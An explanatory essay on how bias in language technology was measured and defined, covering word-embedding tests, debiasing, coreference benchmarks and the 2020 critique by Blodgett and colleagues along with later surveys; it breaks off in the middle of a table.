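# Defining bias in language technology: the 2020 critique by Blodgett and colleagues and the need for a theory of gender

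## How bias in language technology was measured by 2020

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds systems to analyse, translate and generate human language. Since about 2016, many of its researchers have published papers on "bias", mostly on how such systems treat women and men, or Black and white people, differently. In 2020, *Language (Technology) is Power*, by Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, reviewed 146 of these papers and found that many never explained why the behaviour they measured was harmful, or to whom. Two years later, Hannah Devinney, Jenny Björklund and Henrik Björklund extended the critique to gender, finding that most papers on gender bias never say what they take gender to be. Both critiques concern how bias was measured, so judging them requires some knowledge of the methods used.

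Of the 146 papers, 54 dealt with word embeddings, 20 with coreference resolution and 17 with language modelling or dialogue generation. The rest covered tasks such as hate-speech detection, sentiment analysis and machine translation.

### Embeddings, language models and coreference

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space of typically 300 dimensions. A program computes the numbers from a large body of text by tracking which words occur near which others, so words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. The largest version of GloVe, a widely used embedding, draws on 840 billion words of web pages and holds vectors for 2.2 million distinct words. Each word has only one vector, so all the meanings of "man" share one, as do the noun "will" and the name "Will" if the program ignores capitals. Researchers usually measure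 the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed that the same arithmetic yields the pairing in their title when applied to an embedding computed from Google News articles. Engineers at the time used embeddings in document ranking, sentiment analysis and many other applications, so a skew in the vectors looked like a problem for everything built on them.

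A language model assigns probabilities to words in context. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) describes the two common designs. Models such as GPT-2 predict the next word or word-piece in a sequence, while models such as RoBERTa fill in a blank from the words on both sides of it. With either design, a researcher can give the model a fixed opening and compare how probable "a woman" and "a man" are as the next words.

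Coreference resolution is the task of deciding which phrases in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she knew it was too late", English speakers take "she" to be the paramedic. If the sentence ends "even though she was already dead", they take "she" to be the passenger. The pronoun's gender doesn't show which person is meant in either sentence, so a system that relies on it will make mistakes.

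### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists have used the Implicit Association Test since 1998 to measure associations that people may not report. Participants label words as quickly as they can, and the experimenter compares their response times. Most people label flowers pleasant and insects unpleasant much faster than the reverse. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (*Science*, 2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted the test to embeddings, using cosine similarity in place of reaction time. The formula and figures here come from their first draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), which Caliskan signed as Caliskan-Islam.

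The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs four lists of words. X and Y are the targets, two lists of equal length, such as male and female first names. A and B are the attributes, such as career words and family words. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w, A, B) = (average of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (average of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

The score is positive if the word sits closer to the career words and negative if it sits closer to the family words. The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y. To make results comparable across word lists, the researcher also computes an effect size:

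d = (average score in X − average score in Y) ÷ (standard deviation of the scores of all words in X and Y)

Its maximum is 2. In a toy example with invented two-dimensional vectors, the only career word is "office" = (1, 0) and the only family word is "home" = (0, 1).

| Name | Vector | cos with "office" | cos with "home" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Paul | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
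| Amy | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Lisa | (0, 1) | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The test statistic is 1.2 − (−1.2) = 2.4. The male names average 0.6 and the female names −0.6, a difference of 1.2. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.72, so d = 1.2 ÷ 0.72, or roughly 1.66.

A permutation test checks whether such a gap could be an accident of which names went on which list. It reshuffles the names into every possible pair of equal lists and counts how often the gap is at least as large. Four names allow six arrangements, and only the real one reaches 2.4, so the p-value is 1/6, which is too high to be evidence of a real association. The actual career and family test used eight names on each list, which allows 12,870 arrangements.

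On that test, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found an effect size of d = 1.81, with male names closer to career words (p < 0.001). Comparing flowers with insects, using pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes, gave 1.50, and comparing European American with African American first names on the same attributes gave 1.41. The team took its word lists from the earlier psychological studies, dropping only a few names that were too rare in the web text, so it had little room to choose words that favored the results it expected.

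The human version of the career and family test, with 38,797 participants, had an effect size of 0.72, but this does not mean the embedding is two and a half times as biased as people, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words and the denominator is the spread between words, as noted in the draft. Dividing by that spread means that d measures how cleanly the two lists separate, not how large the associations are. If all four scores in the toy case were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.66. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), which reviews the method, also advises caution because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

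### Finding a gender direction and removing it

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove gender associations from an embedding as well as measure them. Their method assumes that if "she" minus "he" and "woman" minus "man" point in roughly the same direction, that direction represents gender in the embedding. Any single pair is noisy ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation), so they used ten: she/he, her/his, woman/man, Mary/John, herself/himself, daughter/son, mother/father, gal/guy, girl/boy and female/male. They then computed the one direction that accounts for most of the variation in the ten differences, scaled it to length 1 and called it g. Researchers later disputed whether word pairs like these adequately represent gender.

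The next step is to decide which words should be neutral. "Queen" and "brother" are gendered by definition and should stay that way, unlike "nurse" and "programmer". The team used dictionary definitions to help pick 218 gender-specific words, then trained a classifier to find others like them. They ended with 6,449 in a vocabulary of three million and treated the rest as neutral. They acknowledged that the choice of words was subjective and should ideally depend on the application.

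Each neutral word b then loses its gender component:

b' = b − (b·g)g

Here the dot product b·g is how far b extends along the gender direction g. Subtracting that much of g from b leaves a vector at right angles to g, and the last operation rescales it to length 1.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "she" = (0.8, 0.6) and "he" = (−0.8, 0.6). Their difference is (1.6, 0), which rescales to g = (1, 0). Let "receptionist" be b = (0.6, 0.8). Its cosine is 0.96 with "she" and 0 with "he". Its gender component b·g is 0.6, so b' = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1). The new vector has a cosine of 0.6 with both pronouns.

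Unlike the toy pronouns, real pairs do not mirror each other exactly, so the team added a step called equalising, which adjusts chosen pairs until their members differ only along g. Afterwards, "babysit" is as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother". But equalising also removes useful distinctions, such as the fact that "grandfather" is also a legal verb and "grandmother" is not.

The team generated the 150 best analogies to she/he before and after the treatment and asked ten crowd workers to judge each one. A majority of workers judged 19% of the analogies to be stereotyped before the treatment and 6% after it. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the treated one with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed. But the analogy generator selects pairs of words that differ along the she/he direction, and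 the treatment removes that direction from neutral words, so much of the improvement follows from how the test works. This makes it weaker evidence that all gender associations are gone from the embedding, and Hafner and colleagues report that debiasing tends to leave the more deeply ingrained ones in place.

### Tests of whole systems

Other researchers measured what finished systems do. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences in which a pronoun refers to someone in a job held mostly by men or mostly by women. The three coreference systems they tested scored on average 21.1 points higher on F1, a 100-point accuracy scale, when the pronoun matched the stereotype. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built Winogender, 720 sentences in sets that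 differ only in the pronoun. Swapping "he" for "she" changed the answer in 68% of pairs for a rule-based system, 28% for a statistical one and 13% for a neural one.

Both sets consist of sentences written to be hard for a machine. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary text, the neural system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, so the bias matters most where other clues are missing. Both teams pointed out that a system can pass these tests and still be biased.

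A third approach compares error rates between groups. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, ran language identifiers on 20,000 tweets. Twitter's own tool recognised 73.7% of the shortest tweets in white-aligned English as English, compared with 54.0% of those in African-American-aligned English. Tweets were classed as aligned with a group if their vocabulary was statistically associated with that group's neighbourhoods, and users were not asked their race. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from 397,340 online biographies and compared how often the predictions were correct for women and men in each of 28 occupations. The classifiers did worse on women, relative to men, in occupations with a smaller share of women. Deleting names and pronouns reduced the gaps but did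 not eliminate them.

Researchers have largely stopped using these methods. They now test chat models by prompting them, using question-answering benchmarks such as BBQ, benchmarks of generated text such as BOLD, and audits with matched prompts that differ only in a person's demographic details. For example, in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six models 697 pairs of equally qualified candidates and asked who was likely to do better and who should.

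### Two kinds of harm, two kinds of claim

Papers on bias usually divide the harm a system might do into two kinds, a distinction that Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, popularised in her 2017 keynote "The Trouble with Bias". Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between social groups. Crawford's example, according to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, was a hypothetical bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans or stereotypes a group or fails to recognise that it exists, even if no one loses a loan or a job as a result. An example is Google Photos labelling Black people as gorillas.

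*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) describes the pair as conceptually dominant in machine learning since 2017, but adds other types of harm in its own classification. The language identifiers above fit best under one of these, which covers services that work worse for some people.

*Bias in Bios* shows how a measured error could lead to an allocational harm. Suppose women make up 20% of surgeons, and a recruiter's software correctly recognises 80% of the male surgeons but only 60% of the female ones. Women are then about 16% of the surgeons it finds (0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.64)). These figures are invented, but De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that when the scarcer gender also has the lower recognition rate, its share shrinks further. As they say, the harm is only potential, since their classifiers did not decide anyone's job.

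The other distinction is between descriptive claims, about how things are or will probably turn out, and normative claims, about how they ought to be. Rudinger and colleagues reported three descriptive figures for the word "manager". Women were 38.5% of managers in US labour statistics, 5.18% of the mentions of managers in a large collection of web news were female, and the three coreference systems predicted no female managers. The claim that a system should link "she" to "manager" as readily as "he" is normative, and someone could accept all three figures and still reject it.

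"Bias" can be descriptive, meaning any systematic difference or deviation, or normative, meaning a difference that someone judges wrong by some standard. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used the descriptive sense, kept the word "prejudice" for harmful cases, and held that only the consequences distinguish the two. On their usage, the 1.50 for flowers and insects and the 1.81 for men's and women's names both count as biases. Bolukbasi and colleagues leaned towards the normative sense. They considered the objection that an embedding merely reflects society, so society is what needs fixing, and replied that machine learning should at least not amplify the stereotypes it picks up.

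## What the 2020 survey of bias papers found, and what later surveys found

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave at least a brief reason for treating the stereotypes in an embedding as a problem. Blodgett and colleagues examined how often other researchers had explained why the behaviour they measured was harmful, and whether their measurements matched their explanations.

### How the team chose and sorted the papers

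The team first searched the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, for papers released before May 2020 with the keywords "bias" or "fairness". It kept papers about social bias and discarded those that used the words in another sense, such as inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that let a learning program generalise from its examples. It also discarded studies that used NLP to measure prejudice in society. To find papers without the keywords, the team followed citations to and from its first batch. It then checked conferences on machine learning, human–computer interaction and the web, as well as recent preprints, and found no relevant papers that it did not already have. The survey covers only written text, not speech.

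For each of the 146 papers, the team recorded a motivation and a technique. The motivation was any description of the problem behind the work, including normative reasoning. The technique was the method the researchers proposed for measuring or reducing bias. The team sorted both into six categories, extending the division between allocational and representational harms. A paper could fall into several categories, so the category counts add up to more than 146.

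| Category | What it covers | Papers by motivation | Papers by technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms | Unfair distribution of resources or opportunities between social groups | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | Spreading negative generalisations about a group | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | Worse performance for some groups, a false picture of how common they are, or denigrating language | 52 | 43 |
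| Questionable correlations | System behaviour that varies with language typically associated with a group | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | A vague description of bias, or none | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys, frameworks and meta-analyses | Papers about other research | 20 | 20 |

One example of a questionable correlation comes from Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), who tested whether sentiment-analysis systems, which rate the emotion in a text, score sentences differently when only the race or gender of the person mentioned changes. A difference in scores looks suspicious, but it doesn't by itself identify anyone who is harmed.

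### The reasons researchers gave

Blodgett and colleagues found that 23 papers, or 16%, gave only a vague reason for the work or none at all. May and colleagues (2019), for example, wrote that popular embeddings are systematically biased against Black people and women, which implicates many NLP systems in "scaling up social injustice". A reader cannot tell from this what makes a bias systematic, which injustice they mean, or how word vectors contribute to it.

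Other researchers named a setting where harm might occur but didn't describe the harm. Brunet and colleagues (2019) warned that using embeddings in translation systems or hiring tools "runs the serious risk of perpetuating problematic biases in important societal contexts". They did not explain what a problematic bias would look like in a hiring tool, how the embedding would produce it, or which applicants it would harm.

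The same label could also cover very different behaviour. Blodgett and colleagues found "racial bias" used to describe embeddings that place African American names closer to unpleasant words, sentiment systems that score a sentence differently when the name in it changes, and toxicity detectors that rate tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive. The first two are biased against people a text is about, while the third is biased against the people who wrote it.

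Researchers had different concerns about bias even when they worked on the same task. Cho and colleagues (2019) worried that a translation system would turn a gender-neutral pronoun into "he" or "she" and offend users who expected fairer treatment. Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) objected to translation systems that pick up stereotypes irrelevant to the task. As a result, the two teams measured different things. Blodgett and colleagues classed the technique used by Cho's team as testing only for questionable correlations, and the one used by Stanovsky's team as also testing for stereotyping and gaps in performance.

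The appendix lists 49 papers, not counting surveys and frameworks, in which researchers gave several motivations at once. The reported figure of 33% must therefore be a share of all 146 papers. The 49 make up 39% of the 126 papers that were not surveys or frameworks. Having several motivations makes it harder to see which one the measurement is supposed to address, though it is not a fault in itself.

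The team also reports that 32% of the papers had no apparent normative concern and often dealt with system performance instead. It cites Saunders and Byrne (2020), who pointed out that too many examples of some gendered forms in the training data lead to translation errors. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made a claim about how systems ought to behave when they held that a text classifier should not base its predictions on group words such as "gay" or "black".

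That 32% is probably too high. It matches the 47 of 146 papers with questionable correlations as a motivation, which include one by Zhang and colleagues, whom the team had just presented as reasoning normatively. According to the lists in the appendix, 32 of the 47 also appear under an allocational or representational harm. Only 15 papers, about 10% of the total, have questionable correlations as their sole motivation. Adding the 23 with vague or missing reasons gives 38, or 26%. By the team's own coding, about a quarter of the papers name no clear harm, not the nearly half that adding 32% and 16% would suggest.

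### Measurements that do not fit the motivation

The table's widest gap is for allocational harms. Researchers named these harms as a motivation in 30 papers (21%) but proposed ways to measure or reduce them in only four.

The gap is even wider when the lists are matched paper by paper. Of the four papers with a technique aimed at allocational harm, two, by Prost and colleagues (2019) and Zhao and colleagues (2020), are among those with vague or missing motivations. Of the 30 papers that raise allocational harm, six are surveys or frameworks, which need not propose a technique. Only two of the other 24 include a technique aimed at that harm. These are *Bias in Bios*, by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which measured only potential harm, and a related paper by Romanov and colleagues (2019).

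Many of the mismatches involve embeddings. Because engineers feed embeddings into other systems, researchers could cite an imagined effect on one of those systems, usually software that filters job applications, and then measure only the vectors. In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018), Zhao and colleagues wrote that CV filters might discriminate and that search engines might rank male computer scientists above female ones. Blodgett and colleagues classed the technique Zhao's team used as a test for stereotyping alone. In the survey, 16% of the papers combined an immediate representational harm with a more distant allocational one in this way. Blodgett and colleagues conclude in their slides on the survey that little is known about which allocational harms NLP systems cause.

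Later work suggests that the mismatch matters in practice. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested common bias metrics on ten large language models and two tasks in which a model's predictions help decide who gets a limited resource. Metrics based on the average gap between groups, or on the distance between their score distributions, did not reliably capture disparities in who received the resource.

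A metric that compares group averages can miss bias. Suppose a model rates five applicants from group A at 9, 9, 3, 2 and 2, and all five from group B at 5. Both groups average 5, so the metric shows no bias. But if an employer interviews the two applicants with the highest ratings, both come from group A.

It is less surprising that no techniques were classed as vague, because a researcher who computes a number has to count something specific. May and colleagues, for instance, began with an undefined social injustice and ended with a test for stereotypes. This is one reason stereotyping is more common among the techniques than among the motivations. The danger is that researchers choose which harm to study based on which test is available.

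Blodgett and colleagues also write that the vast majority of the papers did not engage with relevant research outside NLP. They give no count for this, so it is their judgement from reading the papers, whereas anyone can check the figures in the table against the published lists.

### Exceptions and recommendations

Blodgett and colleagues make an exception for work on stereotyping, which drew more on other fields. The Word Embedding Association Test, for instance, draws on the Implicit Association Test from social psychology. Several groups built tests around the "Angry Black Woman" stereotype, which scholars had already studied at length. May and colleagues, and Tan and Celis (2019), tested for the "double bind", in which people find women who succeed at stereotypically male tasks less likeable than equally successful men. Tan and Celis also used Black feminist scholarship on intersectionality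 to examine how the effects of race and gender combine. The team also uses May and colleagues' paper as its example of a vague motivation, so a paper can evidently use a well-grounded technique and still explain its purpose badly.

The team also praises researchers who looked for bias in places other than a system's predictions or its training data. Sap and colleagues (2019) studied the instructions given to people who label tweets for offensiveness. Annotators who were told about possible dialect differences were significantly less likely to label tweets with features of African-American English as offensive. Cao and Daumé (2019) studied how coreference systems that allow only two genders maintain cisnormativity, the assumption that everyone's gender matches the sex they were assigned at birth. Surveys and frameworks did better than other papers at naming who is harmed. Bender (2019), for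 example, described people who become invisible to search engines because of how they use language.

From these findings and from research in other fields, Blodgett and colleagues derive three recommendations:

1. Ground work on bias in research outside NLP that explores the relationships between language and social hierarchies, and treat representational harms "as harmful in their own right".
2. State explicitly why the system behaviour described as "bias" is harmful, in what ways and to whom, and be "forthright about the normative reasoning" behind these statements.
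3. Examine how people use language in practice by engaging with the lived experiences of members of affected communities, and "interrogate and reimagine the power relations between technologists and such communities".

Blodgett and colleagues use "social hierarchies" to mean rankings of groups that result from an unjust distribution of resources and power. Language helps maintain these hierarchies, for example by labelling groups and passing on stereotypes, which is why, in the team's view, representational harms matter in themselves. The team argues that without this background, researchers risk measuring whatever is convenient.

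The call to rethink power relations responds to the criticism that developers who rely on technical fixes, such as collecting better data or retraining a model, take for granted that the system should exist and keep control of the decisions. As an example of research that begins with the people affected, Blodgett and colleagues cite Hamidi and colleagues (2018), who studied transgender people's experiences with software that guesses gender.

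The survey's counts mainly support the call for explicit statements, because they show how often researchers left such statements out. The proposals about hierarchy and power are based on arguments from sociolinguistics and other fields, so a reader could accept every figure in the survey without accepting those proposals.

### How far to trust the coding

Sorting papers by motivation takes judgement, and some cases were close. Blodgett and colleagues quote a warning by Liu and colleagues (2019) that discriminatory chatbots would spoil the user's experience, and they label this motivation vague in their table of examples. But they explain in an appendix note that they counted the paper under questionable correlations because of a sentence elsewhere in it. They also quote Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) to illustrate vague motivations, although their final lists place that paper under stereotyping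 and questionable correlations.

In surveys of this kind, two people often sort the same papers independently and report how often they agree. Blodgett and colleagues do not report an agreement rate or say how many of them read each paper. Their sample also includes some of their own work, with papers by Blodgett, Daumé and Wallach. They praise Cao and Daumé's study as one of the exceptions, but their criticism of research on African-American English covers Blodgett's earlier papers.

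Some of the survey's decisions made the field look better. For example, it kept ten papers from a contest on resolving ambiguous pronouns out of the vague category, on the grounds that contest entries can't be expected to discuss bias in depth. Including all ten would have raised that category's share from 16% to 23%.

Because the search was thorough, the survey is good evidence of what NLP researchers had written about bias by May 2020. It is not evidence of what they believed, since researchers may have had good reasons that they left out of their papers. It also does not show that their measurements were wrong. A paper can correctly report that software recognises fewer female surgeons than male ones without explaining why that is bad. But without the explanation, readers lose a way to judge whether the researchers measured the right thing.

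### Definitions and reasons since 2020

Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, asked whether researchers define bias at all. They searched the ACL Anthology and the proceedings of the AI conferences FAccT, NeurIPS and AAAI for papers from 2014 onwards. They screened 727 papers and kept 189, most of them about biases related to human identity.

Ghosh and Wilson found no definition beyond examples or formulas in 155 of the 189 papers (82%). Of these, 61 had only examples, such as a translation system that assumes a doctor is a man, and 94 had only a mathematical definition or score. One team, for instance, defined gender bias in image search as the normalised difference between the number of images of each gender. Ghosh and Wilson found a definition in words in the remaining 34 papers.

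Only three papers defined bias explicitly in response to the 2020 critique. In one, Friðriksdóttir and Einarsson (2024) defined gender bias in language models as a tendency "to generate or perpetuate gender stereotypes". In another, Kirk and colleagues (2021) cited the critique and wrote that they would consider both representational and allocational harms, which narrows the subject but hardly defines bias.

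Gender was by far the most common topic, with 151 papers. Researchers treated gender as binary in 138 of these, and in 114 of the 138 they acknowledged this as a limitation, often blaming a lack of datasets with other labels.

In *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (2023), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, including Blodgett, found a much lower rate of unclear concepts. They examined 90 tests from 77 papers, all of which used prompts or sentence templates to test language models for bias. For 11% of the tests, they could not tell which bias the researchers were studying, and for 22%, they could not tell how the researchers thought a good model should behave. Researchers may say they are studying stereotypes about jobs, for example, without specifying whether a model should reflect the real share of women in each job or ignore gender altogether.

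The team called the lack of clarity disappointing because the papers came after the 2020 critique. Not all of them did, since three of the eight influential papers that the search began from date from 2019. Most papers had a single annotator. The team had several people annotate 10% of the papers from the ACL Anthology and described disagreements as infrequent, but gave no rate.

Of the later surveys, Bhandari's *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) came closest to repeating the 2020 survey's questions about why bias is harmful and whom it harms. He examined 20 papers from 2025 on cultural bias, such as a model's tendency to default to Western customs. He found a concrete definition of bias in 75% of them and clear normative reasoning in 45%. In 60%, the researchers identified the people directly affected only vaguely or not at all. In 45%, they used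 techniques that drew on work outside NLP.

These percentages are weak evidence about the field. Bhandari worked alone, on a course project, and picked relevant papers until he had enough for his analysis. He found clear reasoning in nine of the 20 papers, or 45%. Even if he had drawn the papers at random, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 23% to 68%.

His standard for clear reasoning is also unclear. His example is a sentence from a paper on medical advice in Africa, in which the researchers infer from a model's persistent preference for Western treatments that many biases remain in its training. The sentence gives no reason why this preference is bad, though his own summary of the paper mentions that omitting traditional medicine could worsen health inequalities.

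In *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom*, Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) reviewed 146 papers that propose measures of bias (not the same 146 papers as in the 2020 survey). They checked whether researchers gave readers the information needed to act on a result, and argue that the field has largely overlooked this. Someone who learns that a model scores 60 on a bias test, but not what harm the score stands for, has little basis for deciding whether to use the model. Ghosh and Wilson found recommendations for putting the findings into practice in only 20 of the 189 papers they reviewed.

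### Whether researchers ignored the critique

Ghosh and Wilson conclude that researchers "have not since taken their call to heart". Ghosh and Wilson's data show that the practice continued, but not whether it became more or less common.

According to the survey's abstract, 94 of the 155 papers without a definition appeared in the last five years, after the critique, but the introduction gives the figure as 74 of 136. The survey also reports 94 papers with only a mathematical definition, so one count may have been mistakenly replaced with the other.

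Even a correct count of recent papers without a definition would not show whether their share rose or fell over time, because the survey does not report how many of its 189 papers were recent. Suppose 94 recent papers lacked a definition, which leaves 61 older ones that did. If 125 of the 189 papers were recent, the share without a definition fell from 95% (61 of 64) to 75% (94 of 125). If only 100 were recent, it rose from 69% (61 of 89) to 94% (94 of 100).

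The survey teams also applied very different standards. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that 11% of the work they reviewed did not make its idea of bias clear, compared with 25% for Bhandari and 82% for Ghosh and Wilson. Differences between the samples may explain part of this gap, but much of it comes from what each team accepted as clear. Goldfarb-Tarrant's team counted a test as clear if they could tell that its subject was, say, stereotyping or toxic language. Ghosh and Wilson required a definition in words and did not accept a formula.

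A paper can also define bias in words without the normative reasoning that Blodgett and colleagues called for in 2020. Ghosh and Wilson present as clear a definition by Chen and colleagues (2024), who studied bias in people and language models that judge the quality of texts. Chen and colleagues distinguished biases related to the content of a text from biases unrelated to it. The definition is usable, but it mentions no social group or harm. Conversely, researchers who define bias by a formula may explain elsewhere in the paper whom it hurts. The 82% is therefore not an estimate of how many papers lack normative reasoning. Ghosh and Wilson also regard bias as a neutral slant that only sometimes does harm, whereas Blodgett and colleagues hold that analysing bias already involves judging some behaviour harmful.

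The count of three papers probably understates the critique's influence, because it includes only definitions that mention the critique by name, and researchers could follow the advice without citing it there. Ghosh and Wilson report that the 2020 survey gathered more than 1,400 citations in under five years, and that researchers in their sample used it mostly for its definitions of allocational and representational harm. So far more researchers adopted its vocabulary than visibly followed its demand for explicit definitions.

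Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) conducted the broadest recent survey, *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*. They applied topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, to the abstracts of 6,520 AI papers published after 2000. They found 18 topics and two main conceptions of bias, a technical one concerning how well an algorithm performs and a sociotechnical one concerning its social and ethical consequences. Some researchers treated bias as a statistical setting to adjust, a sense that Blodgett and colleagues had deliberately excluded. The word still has several meanings across AI, but word counts in abstracts are not enough to determine whether researchers gave reasons for calling something harmful, so this survey leaves that question open too.

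To find out whether practice improved, at least two people would need to independently apply the 2020 categories to comparable papers from before and after the critique. Blodgett and colleagues published the category of every paper they sorted, so half of the material is already available.

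## Why calling a system biased requires a stated standard

Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to explain why a behaviour is harmful because they regard the analysis of bias as "inherently normative". They assert this more than they argue for it. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every useful model responds differently to different inputs.
2. Only some of these differences are objectionable.
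3. No measurement of the differences shows, by itself, which ones are objectionable.
4. So anyone who calls a difference a bias relies on a standard, whether or not they state it.

Useful models respond differently to different inputs. A spam filter, for example, has to treat spam differently from other messages. A difference in output is therefore not enough to make a system biased in any sense worth worrying about.

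Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, gives three statements about nurses that are all statistically true in the United States. A nurse is a kind of healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue clothing at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. People generally don't object if a program uses the first two facts. But many people find it unacceptable for a party guest to assume that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if the assumption is statistically correct.

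The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Resnik points out that in large collections of text, "nurse" occurs far more often near "hospital" than near "theater", and far more often in sentences with "she" or "her" than in sentences with masculine pronouns. The link with hospitals comes from the meaning of the word, while the link with women comes from how society currently distributes jobs. A program that learns from word counts cannot distinguish these links, because it sees both only as counts. The Word Embedding Association Test has the same limitation. Names and careers scored higher on it than flowers and insects, but the result for names is troubling for reasons other than the size of the score.

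Danks and London (2017) illustrate this with employment figures in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*. Women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers in the United States and 97% of speech and language pathologists. If women are half the population, their share of pathologists is further from their population share (47 points) than their share of engineers is (42 points). Yet Danks and London think the engineering figure is more likely to reflect discrimination, since employers have a history of discriminating against women and not against men. Their judgment relies on that history and a moral standard as well as the two percentages.

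Even plain errors are judged by a standard, accuracy, whether or not anyone states it. Twitter's language tool failed to recognise some English tweets as English, which was wrong by anyone's standard, and it failed more often on tweets in African-American-aligned English. But its accuracy also varied with the length of the tweet, which no one calls discrimination. To single out the gap between dialects, a researcher needs a reason to care about that gap in particular.

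### What a neutral definition can do

The weaker version of the conclusion is that a claim of bias needs some standard. The stronger version, which researchers who define bias neutrally reject, is that the standard is always moral.

Danks and London define bias as "deviation from a standard" and use the word without implying blame. An estimate that misses the true value for a population is statistically biased, and a judgement that departs from a moral norm is morally biased. The same system can therefore be biased by one standard and not by another. In their example, a self-driving car trained only on Pittsburgh traffic may have no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh but will be biased relative to the whole country.

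Sometimes a developer can meet one standard only by violating another. Suppose a program will help decide who gets healthcare, and the existing pattern of care is unjust. Danks and London suggest that developers might deliberately introduce a statistical bias to avoid a moral one, by training the program on data that shows the pattern of care they want instead of the existing one.

Resnik's neutral definition is a formula. He starts from the idea that a biased person has decided in advance, and asks how much a system's output depends on its input:

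B = 1 ÷ D(P(o | a) ‖ P(o))

P(o) is the probability of each output o before the system uses the input, and P(o | a) is the probability given the input a. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 if they are identical. For example, a program that screens job applications might start out equally likely to answer yes or no. If a strong application moves it to 90% yes, D is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms) and the bias, B, is about 2.7. If the same application moves it only to 60%, D is about 0.02 and B is about 50. If the program's answers don't depend on the application at all, D is 0 and B is infinite.

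This calculation involves no moral judgement, and its result differs greatly from what most people mean by bias. A program that rejects everyone gets the highest possible bias score, although it treats no group worse than another. Resnik accepts that bias in this sense can be harmless or useful, and writes that the real question is what "harmful" means.

He therefore offers a second formula, for harmful bias. It measures the distance between the system's outputs and those it would give without access to information that is "normatively unacceptable" to use, such as a protected demographic category. The preprint inverts this distance too, which must be a slip, because a system that didn't use the forbidden information would then have infinite harmful bias. The distance without the inversion fits his explanation. Either way, someone has to decide which information is unacceptable before anyone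 can compute the number.

The neutral view is right about some uses of the word "biased". A statistician who calls an estimator biased is not condemning it, and may even prefer it because it varies less from sample to sample. So Blodgett and colleagues go too far if they mean that every use of the word is a moral judgement. But a weaker version of their conclusion holds, because on Danks and London's own definition "this model is biased" is incomplete until the speaker says what the model deviates from. Danks and London call the accusation "uninformative" without that standard.

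A neutral finding also cannot support a recommendation by itself. A researcher who finds that a model departs from the population figures has to add that the departure is bad before recommending that the developer retrain it. In the 2020 survey, 16% of the papers gave only a vague reason for the work or none at all, which is not enough to support such a recommendation.

The philosophical paper *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* doubts that the neutral sense can work in ethical debates. It considers defining an algorithm as biased if its predictions are more accurate for some classes of people than for others, and objects that listeners will still hear an accusation. The objection seems right for papers that open with a warning about injustice and then report a difference between averages. It is less convincing for technical work, where readers have known the neutral sense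 for decades.

### One set of stories, three verdicts

Suppose a researcher asks a language model for 100 short stories about a nurse without mentioning gender. The nurse is "she" in 70 stories and "he" in the other 30. Whether the model is biased depends on the baseline, the output the researcher expects from an unbiased system. Women have made up 85% to 90% of registered nurses in recent US labour statistics, and the table uses 87%.

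| Standard | Output of an unbiased model | Verdict on the 100 stories |
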